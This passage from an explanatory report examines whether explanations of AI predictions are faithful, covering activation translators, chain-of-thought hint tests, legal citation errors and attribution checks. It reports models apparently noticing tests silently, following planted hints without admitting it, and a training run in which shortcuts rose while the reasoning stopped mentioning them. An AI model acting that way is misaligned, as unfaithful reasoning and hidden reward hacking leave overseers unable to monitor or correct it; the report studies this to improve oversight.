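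Lindsey is more optimistic about translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator built from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to contain useful information about the activations.

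The descriptions became more informative during training and revealed things the model hadn't written down. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers found cases where it apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They used other methods to confirm the results.

But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Suppose the activations represent an elderly patient with an infected wound. A description that adds "recently treated with steroids" might let the second copy rebuild them just as well, even if nothing in the model's computation represented steroids. The false detail would be medically plausible, so a physician would have little reason to question it.

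Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. On a ward, a translation such as "possible drug reaction" could prompt a physician to check the drug chart, but it wouldn't be reliable enough to enter in the patient's record as the reason for the model's prediction.

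## Explaining in words: reasons written by language models

The simplest way to get reasons from a language model is to ask for them. The answer comes in ordinary sentences and in the expert's own vocabulary, which makes it easy to read but doesn't make it faithful. Suppose the screen shows a 45% risk of sepsis, followed by "Raised lactate and fever suggest an infection that is damaging the organs." Three different procedures could have produced that sentence:

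| Where the text came from | What ties it to the 45% |
|---|---|
| A chain of thought, which a language model wrote before its answer | The text was part of the model's input when it produced the figure. |
| A reason that the same model wrote after its answer | The same network read the same record, but the figure came first. |
| A language model's description of a separate sepsis model | Only the information that the software passed from one model to the other |

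A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so a chain of thought can influence the answer. But the model also has the whole patient record as input. It may get the 45% mainly from the antibiotic order, even if it writes only about lactate and fever.

A reason written after the answer can't have influenced it. To see how loosely the two are connected, a team could change the 45% in the transcript to 10% and ask for reasons again. If the model writes equally fluent reasons for 10%, the team can learn little from its reasons about where either figure came from.

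A language model can accurately explain another model's prediction if it receives the right facts, such as that model's output when the antibiotic order is removed from the patient's record. If it receives only the record and the 45% prediction, it has to guess which parts of the record led to that number.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually measure the faithfulness of written reasons by changing the input. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation has to mention the hint.

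According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt could influence a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues found in 2025 that models also made up reasons after the fact on realistic prompts with no planted bias. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

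Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions with hints such as "The correct answer is option B." The table shows what happened when the hint was wrong:

| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
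| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Claude chose the wrong answer on 80 questions but mentioned the hint on only 51, so on at least 29 it followed the hint without saying so. Mentioning the hint didn't stop it from following it. Newer models have replaced all three, and weaknesses can change between generations. Turpin and colleagues found that the position of the correct answer in the examples could sway older models, but it had little effect on the models that Afolabi and colleagues tested.

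A colleague's note in a hospital record that says "probably septic" could act as a hint, much like "the correct answer is option B". If a language model reads the note and predicts a high risk, the physician needs to know how much of that prediction came from the note. The team can find out by running the model again without the note, as with the antibiotic order, rather than relying on the model's explanation to mention it.

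How often a model is counted as admitting that it used a hint depends on what counts as an admission. Afolabi and colleagues used software that searched for phrases referring to the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a stricter test, in which three other language models judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentioned the hint only to dismiss it did not count. But the judges saw only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they could have missed a later admission.

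Many products hide the model's reasoning from the expert and show only a short answer with a few reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had swayed one of 12 openly available reasoning models. The hidden reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates from 19.6% to 94.7% depending on the model. A team that tests the hidden reasoning therefore can't assume that its results also hold for the visible answer.

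### Removing the evidence

Another test is to remove evidence that the model cited and check whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked models to quote the part of the question supporting each reasoning step, then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models, most of them openly available, on 150 medical exam questions. In one question, about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not. Across all models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

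These low figures don't prove that the other reasons were false. In the sepsis points score from the section on readable models, a patient with all four findings gets 6 points, which means a risk of 88%. Removing any one finding leaves at least 4 points and a 50% risk, still above the hospital's 30% threshold for treatment. Under the removal test, none of the four findings would appear to matter, although together they are the complete and faithful explanation.

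The same problem may explain a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Cited concepts passed the test more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). An easy case often contains several clues that each point to the right answer, so removing one doesn't change the answer. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalize them.

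Chance could also raise the score for wrong answers. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two runs on the same unchanged question will give different answers 42% of the time. Bolla and colleagues found that models whose answers varied more also scored higher on the removal test, which fits this explanation. A fair test would rerun the unchanged question several times to measure how often the answer changes by chance, and count only the changes beyond that rate.

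Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with each other. On average, two models gave the same answer to 81% of questions, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. Some of that gap may come from different wording for the same concept. Still, if a hospital asks a second model to confirm a diagnosis, agreement on the answer doesn't confirm the reasons.

### When Google's training penalized the reasoning

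The connection between a chain of thought and the answer can also weaken during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presents Google's safety work on its new model. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not used for any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

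A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

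This was one run, and it did not involve medicine or law. But a supplier could create the same incentive by rewarding a model for reasons that physicians like. If physicians give low ratings to "a colleague has already ordered antibiotics", the model may learn to omit that reason while still basing its prediction on the order. A buyer should ask whether the supplier trained the model on ratings of its reasoning.

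Changes to a model's design could further weaken the connection between its written reasoning and its computation. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* discusses a report that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation between written words, so less of its work has to appear in the text. The report did not find that this had caused a problem in practice.

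### Claims that an expert can check

Written reasons can still be useful when the expert can check them without trusting the model. If the model writes "Lactate was 3.1 at 6:40", a clinician can look for that value in the patient's record. Anyone can redo a multiplication, and a lawyer can read a cited ruling. For these checks, it doesn't matter how the model found the evidence.

Reasons written by a language model can give a lawyer a deep explanation of a legal conclusion, even when no deep explanation of the model is available. In an unfair-dismissal claim, the text might tie each step of the argument to the statute, a page in the file or a ruling. The lawyer can check each step and then use the argument before the tribunal.

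However, checking what the text contains won't reveal what it leaves out. Every citation may be accurate even though a more recent ruling reached the opposite conclusion. The lawyer still has to search for contrary authority, just as the physician has to look for findings that the text doesn't mention.

### How often legal citations are wrong

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts citation errors into five kinds: a case that doesn't exist, a name that belongs to a different case, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a real case that doesn't support the point. The first two take a moment to check in a good database, but someone has to read the ruling to check the last.

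They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations for the first two kinds of error. The error rate fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest they tested. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one error at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and they cite less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

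*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 1,264 of them from 2026. A large share of the 2,203 matters, 933, involved a real authority cited for a proposition it didn't support. The tracker counts matters in which courts noticed a problem, so its figures can't be converted into an error rate.

Specialized legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, but an older evaluation that Demir cites found errors on 17% to 33% of queries. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) explains that a model can misstate a ruling even when the authoritative text has been retrieved. Retrieval makes checking easier, but the lawyer still has to read the ruling.

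Measured error rates also depend on the database used for checking, as *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues. Suppose a model gives 100 citations and invents 5 of them. If the database lacks 10 of the 95 real cases, an automatic check will count 15 citations as invented.

Demir tested what language models do when the right authority isn't available. Each question gave a passage from a US court opinion and five possible holdings (legal conclusions) of the case that the passage cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six models, mostly inexpensive and run on low reasoning settings, picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

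Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, but answered "none of these" on 26% of the questions that did have a right holding. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model gave the same answer halved the number of wrong citations. Whether that is worth the extra work depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unneeded lookup, preventing 7 wrong citations justifies up to 70 unneeded lookups.

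Software can help find wrong citations, but it raises many false alarms. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a system built on GPT-5 caught 84.4% of planted errors with an F1 score of 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong. It reliably caught invented cases but found only 52.8% of wrong page numbers.

### Explaining a diabetes prediction with retrieved documents

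A clinical system can cite documents too. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, posted November 2026) describes one that combines two models. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A language model then retrieves medical articles, makes its own prediction from the same patient data, and explains it with references. The system shows the explanation only if the two predictions agree.

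The random forest and the language model agreed on 82% of test patients, but their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. The random forest was right for 75% of patients and the language model for 71%. Since there were only two possible answers, this means both were right for 64% of patients and both were wrong for 18%. So when the screen showed an explanation, the prediction was wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 25% for the random forest alone.

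The text also explains the language model's prediction, not the random forest's. Two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so the explanation could be unfaithful to the model the hospital relies on. The language model can instead put the random forest's prediction and its LIME weights into words, which ties the text more closely to that prediction but introduces LIME's weaknesses.

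One published example shows why references help. A language model wrote that a patient's glucose level of 187 mg/dL meant diabetes because it was above the prediabetes range of 110 to 125. That range is for fasting blood, but the dataset records glucose two hours into a sugar-drink test, where the usual cut-off for diabetes is 200. This measurement alone therefore doesn't support the diagnosis, although the patient did have diabetes.

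A clinician could catch this by comparing the range in the article with the type of test. According to the text, the retrieved documents also give no specific criteria for diagnosing diabetes, and one of the documents it lists as relevant is an article about the statistical mean. Mannocci and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians notice such problems. Fluent reasoning can make experts less likely to look for them, as a later section explains.

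### Letting detectors decide and a language model write

A language model's text is much easier to control when the model has a narrower job. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) describes a design for helping engineers work out whether the process, the instrument or the data link caused an odd sensor reading.

1. Fixed detectors analyze the readings and decide on the cause, or report that they can't determine it.
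2. The software gives a language model on a local computer the decision, the evidence for it and a list of permitted next checks.
3. The language model writes a short explanation and picks a check.
4. Six rules test the reply. It must have the right format, name the cause that the detectors chose, contain only numbers from the supplied facts, recommend a check that belongs to that cause, not assert a different cause, and stay within 80 words.
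5. If the reply breaks a rule or the model doesn't respond, the software fills in a fixed template with the cause, the evidence and a check.

The rule on numbers allows rounding. A figure with *d* decimal places passes if it is within ½ × 10^(−*d*) of a number in the facts. If the facts contain 7.43, a figure with one decimal place must be within 0.05 of it, so 7.4 passes and 7.5 does not.

Klymenko tested the design on 260 simulated incidents with four language models, running one of them through two software frameworks. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four failed only because a closing bracket was missing. When the model server failed, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds.

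The test also supports leaving the decision to the detectors:

| Who decided the cause | Correct |
|---|---|
| The detectors | 90% |
| A language model with the detectors' evidence but not their decision | 47% to 59% |
| A language model with only the raw readings | 5% to 41% |

The language models couldn't reliably correct the detectors either. The most accurate one found the true cause in 9 of the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, but it was wrong in 89 of the 234 that they got right. These were small, openly available models, and larger ones might do better.

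The 99.7% pass rate measures whether the explanations followed rules about the form of the text, not whether they were faithful, and the prompt had told the models what the rules were. In the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, every explanation that passed stated the detectors' wrong cause, as the rules require. Klymenko also read 50 of the accepted explanations and rated 46 as faithful to the evidence. All four failures were among the 20 written by one model. An independent rating by engineers would be stronger evidence, because Klymenko built the system.

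An explanation can also pass while giving the engineer little information. The smallest model took 0.23 seconds, but only 14% of its explanations included a measurement from the evidence, and most just restated what the cause meant. The largest model took about 15 seconds, and 65% of its explanations included one. Klymenko suggests showing the template immediately and replacing it when the better text is ready.

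A hospital could use the same design with the readable sepsis model, which would calculate both the 45% output and the 27% it would give without the antibiotic order. The language model might then write "the antibiotic order accounts for 27% of the risk". That is false, but it passes the rule on numbers because 27 is among the facts. In Klymenko's test, two explanations contained the same kind of mistake. They gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor had been stuck, when it was the time the detectors took to decide. The hospital should use a fixed sentence for the statement that matters most to the decision, "Without the antibiotic order, the output would have been 27%", and let the language model write only the text around it.

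## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model

A team can test an explanation against the model before any expert sees it. The five checks below need only the model, its data and computer time. Each can expose a different kind of failure, but none proves that an explanation is faithful.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ran three of these checks on C-MAPSS, the NASA jet-engine data described earlier. They trained small neural networks to forecast an engine's remaining useful life (RUL) from its last 30 cycles of sensor readings. Each explanation scores every cell in a grid of sensors and cycles. They compared three methods:

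- Integrated Gradients adds up how the forecast responds as the readings move from average values to the real ones.
- Occlusion blanks out a few cells at a time and records the change in the forecast.
- Attention shows which cycles received the most weight inside a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### Deleting and inserting the highlighted inputs

If an explanation has found the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output a lot. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the 20% of cells with the highest scores with average readings and measured how far the forecast moved. For the insertion test, they started from a grid of average readings, restored the original readings in only those cells, and measured how far the forecast still was from the original.

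| Method | Change after deletion (higher is better) | Gap after insertion (lower is better) | Rank agreement under noise | Rank agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 cycles | 11.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 10.7 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 cycles | 39.1 cycles | 0.98 | Not tested |

Attention did much worse on deletion and insertion, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The attention scores came from the Transformer, while the other two methods explained an LSTM, a network that reads the cycles in order. The Transformer may react less to any deletion. Attention also gives every sensor in a cycle the same score, so its top 20% consists of six whole cycles, while the other methods could pick out individual sensors. Those shared scores are still a good reason not to use attention to tell an engineer which sensor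 mattered.

The study also lacks a random control. The attention scores would be barely better than chance if deleting a random 20% of cells moved the Transformer's forecast by 12 cycles, but they would be informative if it moved the forecast by only 2. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) includes this control. On 30 sales series, deleting inputs in order of importance disrupted the forecasts much faster than deleting them in random order, and the result held for all five random samples of comparison data.

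Deletion can miss inputs whose effects cancel out. If one sensor adds 20 cycles to a forecast and another subtracts 20, removing both may leave the forecast unchanged, even though both affected it. The team can avoid this by deleting the inputs that raised the forecast separately from those that lowered it.

The evidence is also limited to 40 engines in the table, and the LSTM's typical error was about 15.5 cycles. On two harder sets, each with six operating conditions and 20 engines, deletion moved the forecast by 61 and 52 cycles for occlusion but only 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. The near-tie in the table may therefore not hold for other engines.

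### When deletion creates unrealistic inputs

The altered engine records can be unrealistic, like the nonexistent patients in SHAP's calculations. An exhaust temperature doesn't drop to the average for one cycle and then jump back, so the forecast may change because the readings look strange, not because they have lost information. Sarpong and Commey cite research showing that this effect alone can make an explanation appear faithful.

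The replacement value can also determine which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) tested more than 15 methods on an image network and found that the deletion ranking changed with the replacement. They proved that this happens even with a weighted sum. Suppose sensor A has a weight of 10 and a reading of 0.1, while sensor B has a weight of 2 and a reading of 3. Replacing each reading with zero changes the output by 1 for A and 6 for B. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each reading changes the output by an average of 5 for A and 1 for B.

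When the replacement is zero, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods for explaining a weighted sum. In the jet-engine study, both methods and the deletion test used zero (the average reading) as their starting point or replacement. The test may therefore have favored these methods, and would be worth repeating with another replacement, such as readings from a healthy engine.

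One fix is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The team deletes the inputs the explanation ranks highest from all the data, trains a new model, and compares its accuracy with that of a model retrained after random deletions. The new model is trained on data with gaps, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and the new model isn't the one the hospital uses. It may learn to rely on a related input that the original model ignored, and then its accuracy won't fall even if the explanation was right.

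The gaps left by deleting data can reveal the answer, since a round hole in a scan suggests a round tumor. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes how this problem led to ROAD, a test that fills the gaps with estimated values and needs no retraining. But a good estimate can restore the deleted information. If a program fills in a missing temperature from a pressure that always rises with it, the forecast will hardly change.

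Picard and colleagues found a similar trade-off among existing replacements, where those that removed more information also produced less realistic images. Insertion gave steadier rankings than deletion, but 80% of its score came from highly unrealistic images. Making the inputs realistic may not improve the explanations. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) found that realistic in-between images made by generative AI did not consistently improve Integrated Gradients, but starting from random noise instead of a black image did help.

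A developer can also tune explanations to the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that directly optimizes the deletion and insertion scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimized insertion and found that even black images with no content could produce high confidence. A good score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness when the method was designed to optimize that score.

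No replacement solves all these problems. The team should use at least two, compare each with random deletions of the same size and shape, and trust a ranking of methods only if it holds for all of them.

### Randomizing the model's weights

A heat map can look sensible without depending on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. Maps from Grad-CAM and simple gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp outlines, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

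The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. If a map for a scan looks the same after training on random diagnoses, it can't be showing what the network learned about the disease. Deletion might not reveal this problem, because blanking out an object's edges would change almost any network's output.

People can also misjudge the result by eye. The outline of a bird remained visible in Integrated Gradients maps after several layers were randomized, but the scores no longer matched the original ones on which pixels counted for the prediction and which against.

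The randomization test is useful for finding maps that ignore the model, but not for ranking the rest. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that pure noise scores very well, because two random maps have almost nothing in common. It also showed that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random, because if the lower layers don't respond to a lake in a photograph, for example, the upper layers can't either. In the paper's deletion tests, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat simple gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

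The test result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from a method called RISE looked almost identical before and after full randomization by cosine similarity (0.999), but their top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 9.6%, about what chance would produce. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, also compares maps from different randomized models with each other, which gives a useful reference level.

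### Retraining with another seed

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second LSTM with a different seed and compared its explanations with the first one's on the same 40 engines. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* inputs whose ranks differ by *d*, the formula is:

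ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose one network ranks five sensors A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, C, A, E, D. Sensor A, the most important to the first network, is third for the other. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, which is close to the 0.63 and 0.56 in the jet-engine study.

Explanations that disagree in this way can still be faithful. Two training runs can produce models that rely on different inputs, as with the heart-tracing networks, and faithful explanations of those models have to differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no method can at once rank all of them, stay faithful to each model and give the same ranking after retraining. It also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

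Clinical models have the same problem. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined a group of models built from the Framingham heart data. The two blood-pressure readings ranked as the most important inputs in one model and near the bottom in others.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each input's contribution over at least 25 models, which brought ranking reversals below 1%. Interchangeable inputs then rank as tied. But the average describes the group of models, so it may be wrong about the single model that produced a patient's score.

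SHAP's random sampling can also make its explanations of the same prediction differ between runs, as LIME's do. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two SHAP runs on the same credit model and applicant shared none of their top three reasons. On larger datasets, this sampling usually caused more disagreement between explanations than retraining did. The team should therefore rerun the explanation on the unchanged model before attributing differences to training.

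### Adding realistic noise

An explanation shouldn't change completely because a sensor reading changes slightly. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by adding random noise equal to about 5% of each sensor's normal variation. The rankings from all three methods stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.98.

That result is not evidence of faithfulness, because a program that highlighted the last six cycles for every engine would score a perfect 1.0 without using the network. Attention was as stable as the other methods, although deleting the cells it ranked highest had the least effect. The noise test detects explanations that are too unstable to use, but not ones that are consistently wrong.

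The noise should also match the variation the model meets in use. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their 5% noise level is a convention, not a measured sensor error. Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose and rotation of synthetic mammograms, and the heat maps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. The team should also record the model's output, because if noise moves a forecast from 40 cycles to 25, the explanation ought to change too.

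### Planting a known shortcut

Nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model, but a team can train a copy for which part of the explanation is known. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children in one age group. They then tested whether the network relied on the tag by adding it to X-rays that the network had placed in other groups. They concluded that it did if more than 85% switched to the tagged group, and that it didn't if fewer than 10% switched.

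The heat maps revealed the visible tag when the researchers knew what to look for, but worked less well for a blurred background. On ordinary X-rays without the tag, they gave no clear sign that the network was faulty. They could also highlight the tag when the network ignored it.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured how serious such false alarms can be. They trained some networks to tell cats from dogs using images with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. These networks clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it appeared equally often on both animals. The watermark hardly affected the accuracy of others trained on images where it was equally common on cats and dogs.

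Five heat-map methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether or not the watermark had been informative in the network's training. That difference in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in the area's importance. A simple edge filter also highlighted the watermark. A heat map that highlights a planted shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, unless the same method leaves the shortcut unmarked for a network that ignores it.

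*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can reveal unknown shortcuts, but its test compares models with and without the shortcut, and a hospital may have no clean model to compare. Real shortcuts may also be harder to see than a tag. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found signs that shortcuts in chest X-rays are spread across the whole image, though this was not certain.

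To test an explanation method for a sepsis model, the team could add a meaningless ward code to most records of patients with sepsis and train a copy of the model on the altered data. The method should assign the code a large contribution in that copy and almost none in another copy trained with random codes. Passing this test supports the explanation method, but doesn't show that the model in use is free of shortcuts.

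### A scorecard for medical devices

Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard for reporting such results. One part describes the method, its users and task, its known failures and how the developer validated it. The other reports the method's consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness.

They tried the first three measures on two heat-map methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, using 150 synthetic mammograms. Half contained a lesion whose exact position was known because the images were synthetic. Ablation CAM's heat maps matched the lesions better and were more faithful to the model. When the researchers blanked out the area that Eigen CAM highlighted most, the model's accuracy held up, so the model probably hadn't depended on that area.

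Plausibility and fidelity agreed in that case, but they need separate scores for models like the flawed classifier described earlier, which relied on patient information in the background. For that classifier, a map that highlights the tumor might score 0.9 for plausibility and 0.2 for fidelity, while a map that highlights the patient information might score 0.1 and 0.8. If the hospital averaged the two scores, the tumor map would get 0.55 and the other 0.45, so the hospital would choose the map that doesn't show the fault.

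The framework sets no pass marks, so developers have to choose and justify their own. Its first check, consistency, wouldn't have eliminated any of the three jet-engine methods, judging by the noise test.

### The minimum test record

The team should set its limits before seeing the results. It should record the model version, the explanation settings and the number of cases, and report the model's accuracy and the explanation's plausibility separately.

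| Check | What to record | When to reject the method |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Results for two replacement values, beside random deletions of the same size and shape | It does no better than random |
| Random weights | Overlap of the top inputs before and after, beside the overlap between two randomized models | The explanation stays the same when the whole model is random |
| Seeds | The top inputs in repeated runs on one model, then in several retrained models | The top inputs keep changing on the same model, even with larger samples |
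| Noise | Changes in the explanation and the output under measured, everyday variation | The top inputs change substantially while the output doesn't |
| Planted shortcut | The shortcut's importance in a model that uses it and in one that doesn't | The explanations of the two models look alike |

Disagreement between retrained models is a reason to repeat the tests after every update and to avoid treating one model's ranking as a fact about the disease or the engine. Disagreement alone does not justify rejecting a method.

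Nguyen and colleagues advise engineers to record the model's accuracy, a deletion curve and the agreement between seeds. If deleting the 20% of the input that the heatmap ranks highest barely changes the forecast, they say the heatmap should not be treated as a diagnosis. By the standard in the table, Integrated Gradients and occlusion remain candidates for the jet engines, but both still need to be compared with a random control and tested with random weights and a planted shortcut.

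## Testing whether the explanation helps experts decide

An explanation can pass every test of whether it matches the model without improving experts' decisions. To find out whether it helps, the team has to compare the decisions of experts who see the explanation with those of experts who don't.

### Designing the trial

Suppose the hospital wants to test whether the line "Without the antibiotic order, the output would have been 27%" in the sepsis alert helps physicians decide. It asks physicians from surgical wards what they would have done for past patients whose final diagnosis is known, and gives them the same 20 seconds to read the alert. It randomly assigns half of the physicians to see the prediction alone and half to see it with the explanation.

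The prediction-only group is essential because a prediction can help without any explanation. In the neurosurgeon trial mentioned earlier, from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The heat map therefore added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that surgeons made because of it were incorrect. Without the prediction-only group, it would have seemed to add 6 points. The review still counts this trial among the 23 out of 34 that found a positive effect on decisions, so that count partly reflects the benefit of the predictions.

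Few trials recruit the people who would use the system. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of heat maps, of which only 8.8% involved experts in the subject of the images. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices.

The trial should also follow the order of events on the ward. Researchers often ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, to see whether the advice changes their minds. But this step can affect the result. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, the harm from showing the model's weights disappeared when people made their own estimates first. The hospital should ask for a first opinion in the trial only if its physicians will also have to record one in practice.

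The trial needs plenty of cases in which the model is wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 100 cases contains about five errors, and one unusually obvious error can shift the measured share of errors that physicians catch by up to 20 percentage points. The hospital can add more of the model's real errors from its records and then weight the results to match the real error rate. But if it adds too many, physicians may trust the model less than they would on the ward.

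The main outcome should be decision quality, because experts' satisfaction is a poor guide to it. In the medical imaging review, 24 of the 33 studies that formally measured trust found that explanations raised it. Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for example by checking whether clinicians accepted wrong predictions. Two of those six found a benefit and two found harm. Another study in the review found that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output.

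### Why overall accuracy misleads

Researchers call it overreliance when someone follows a wrong prediction, and underreliance when someone rejects a right one. An explanation can reduce one while increasing the other. In this invented trial, experts make yes-or-no decisions, so overriding a wrong prediction always gives the right answer:

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 80% | 92% |
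| Wrong predictions overridden | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy if the model is right in 80% of cases | 76% | 81.6% |
| Accuracy if the model is right in 60% of cases | 72% | 71.2% |

The third row comes from 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% without the explanation and 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 40% = 81.6% with it. The explanation seems to have helped by 5.6 points, but the experts have become worse at catching errors. In 1,000 cases, they reject 96 fewer correct predictions and follow 40 more wrong ones.

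The explanation raises the first rate by 12 points and lowers the second by 20, so it helps only when the model's accuracy is above 20 / (12 + 20), or 62.5%. If accuracy later drops to 60%, perhaps because the hospital starts admitting different patients, the explanation does slight harm. A hospital that knew only the overall accuracy couldn't have calculated this threshold.

Adding the two rates gives a rough measure of how well experts tell right predictions from wrong ones. Someone who follows 70% of predictions at random will follow 70% of the right ones and override 30% of the wrong ones, for a sum of 100. Any other rate of random following also gives 100. In the table, the sum falls from 140 to 132 with the explanation, so the experts become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two problems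 more formally. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker and divides their losses into those from relying on the AI too much or too little and those from failing to tell the cases apart.

### Agreeing more often without noticing more errors

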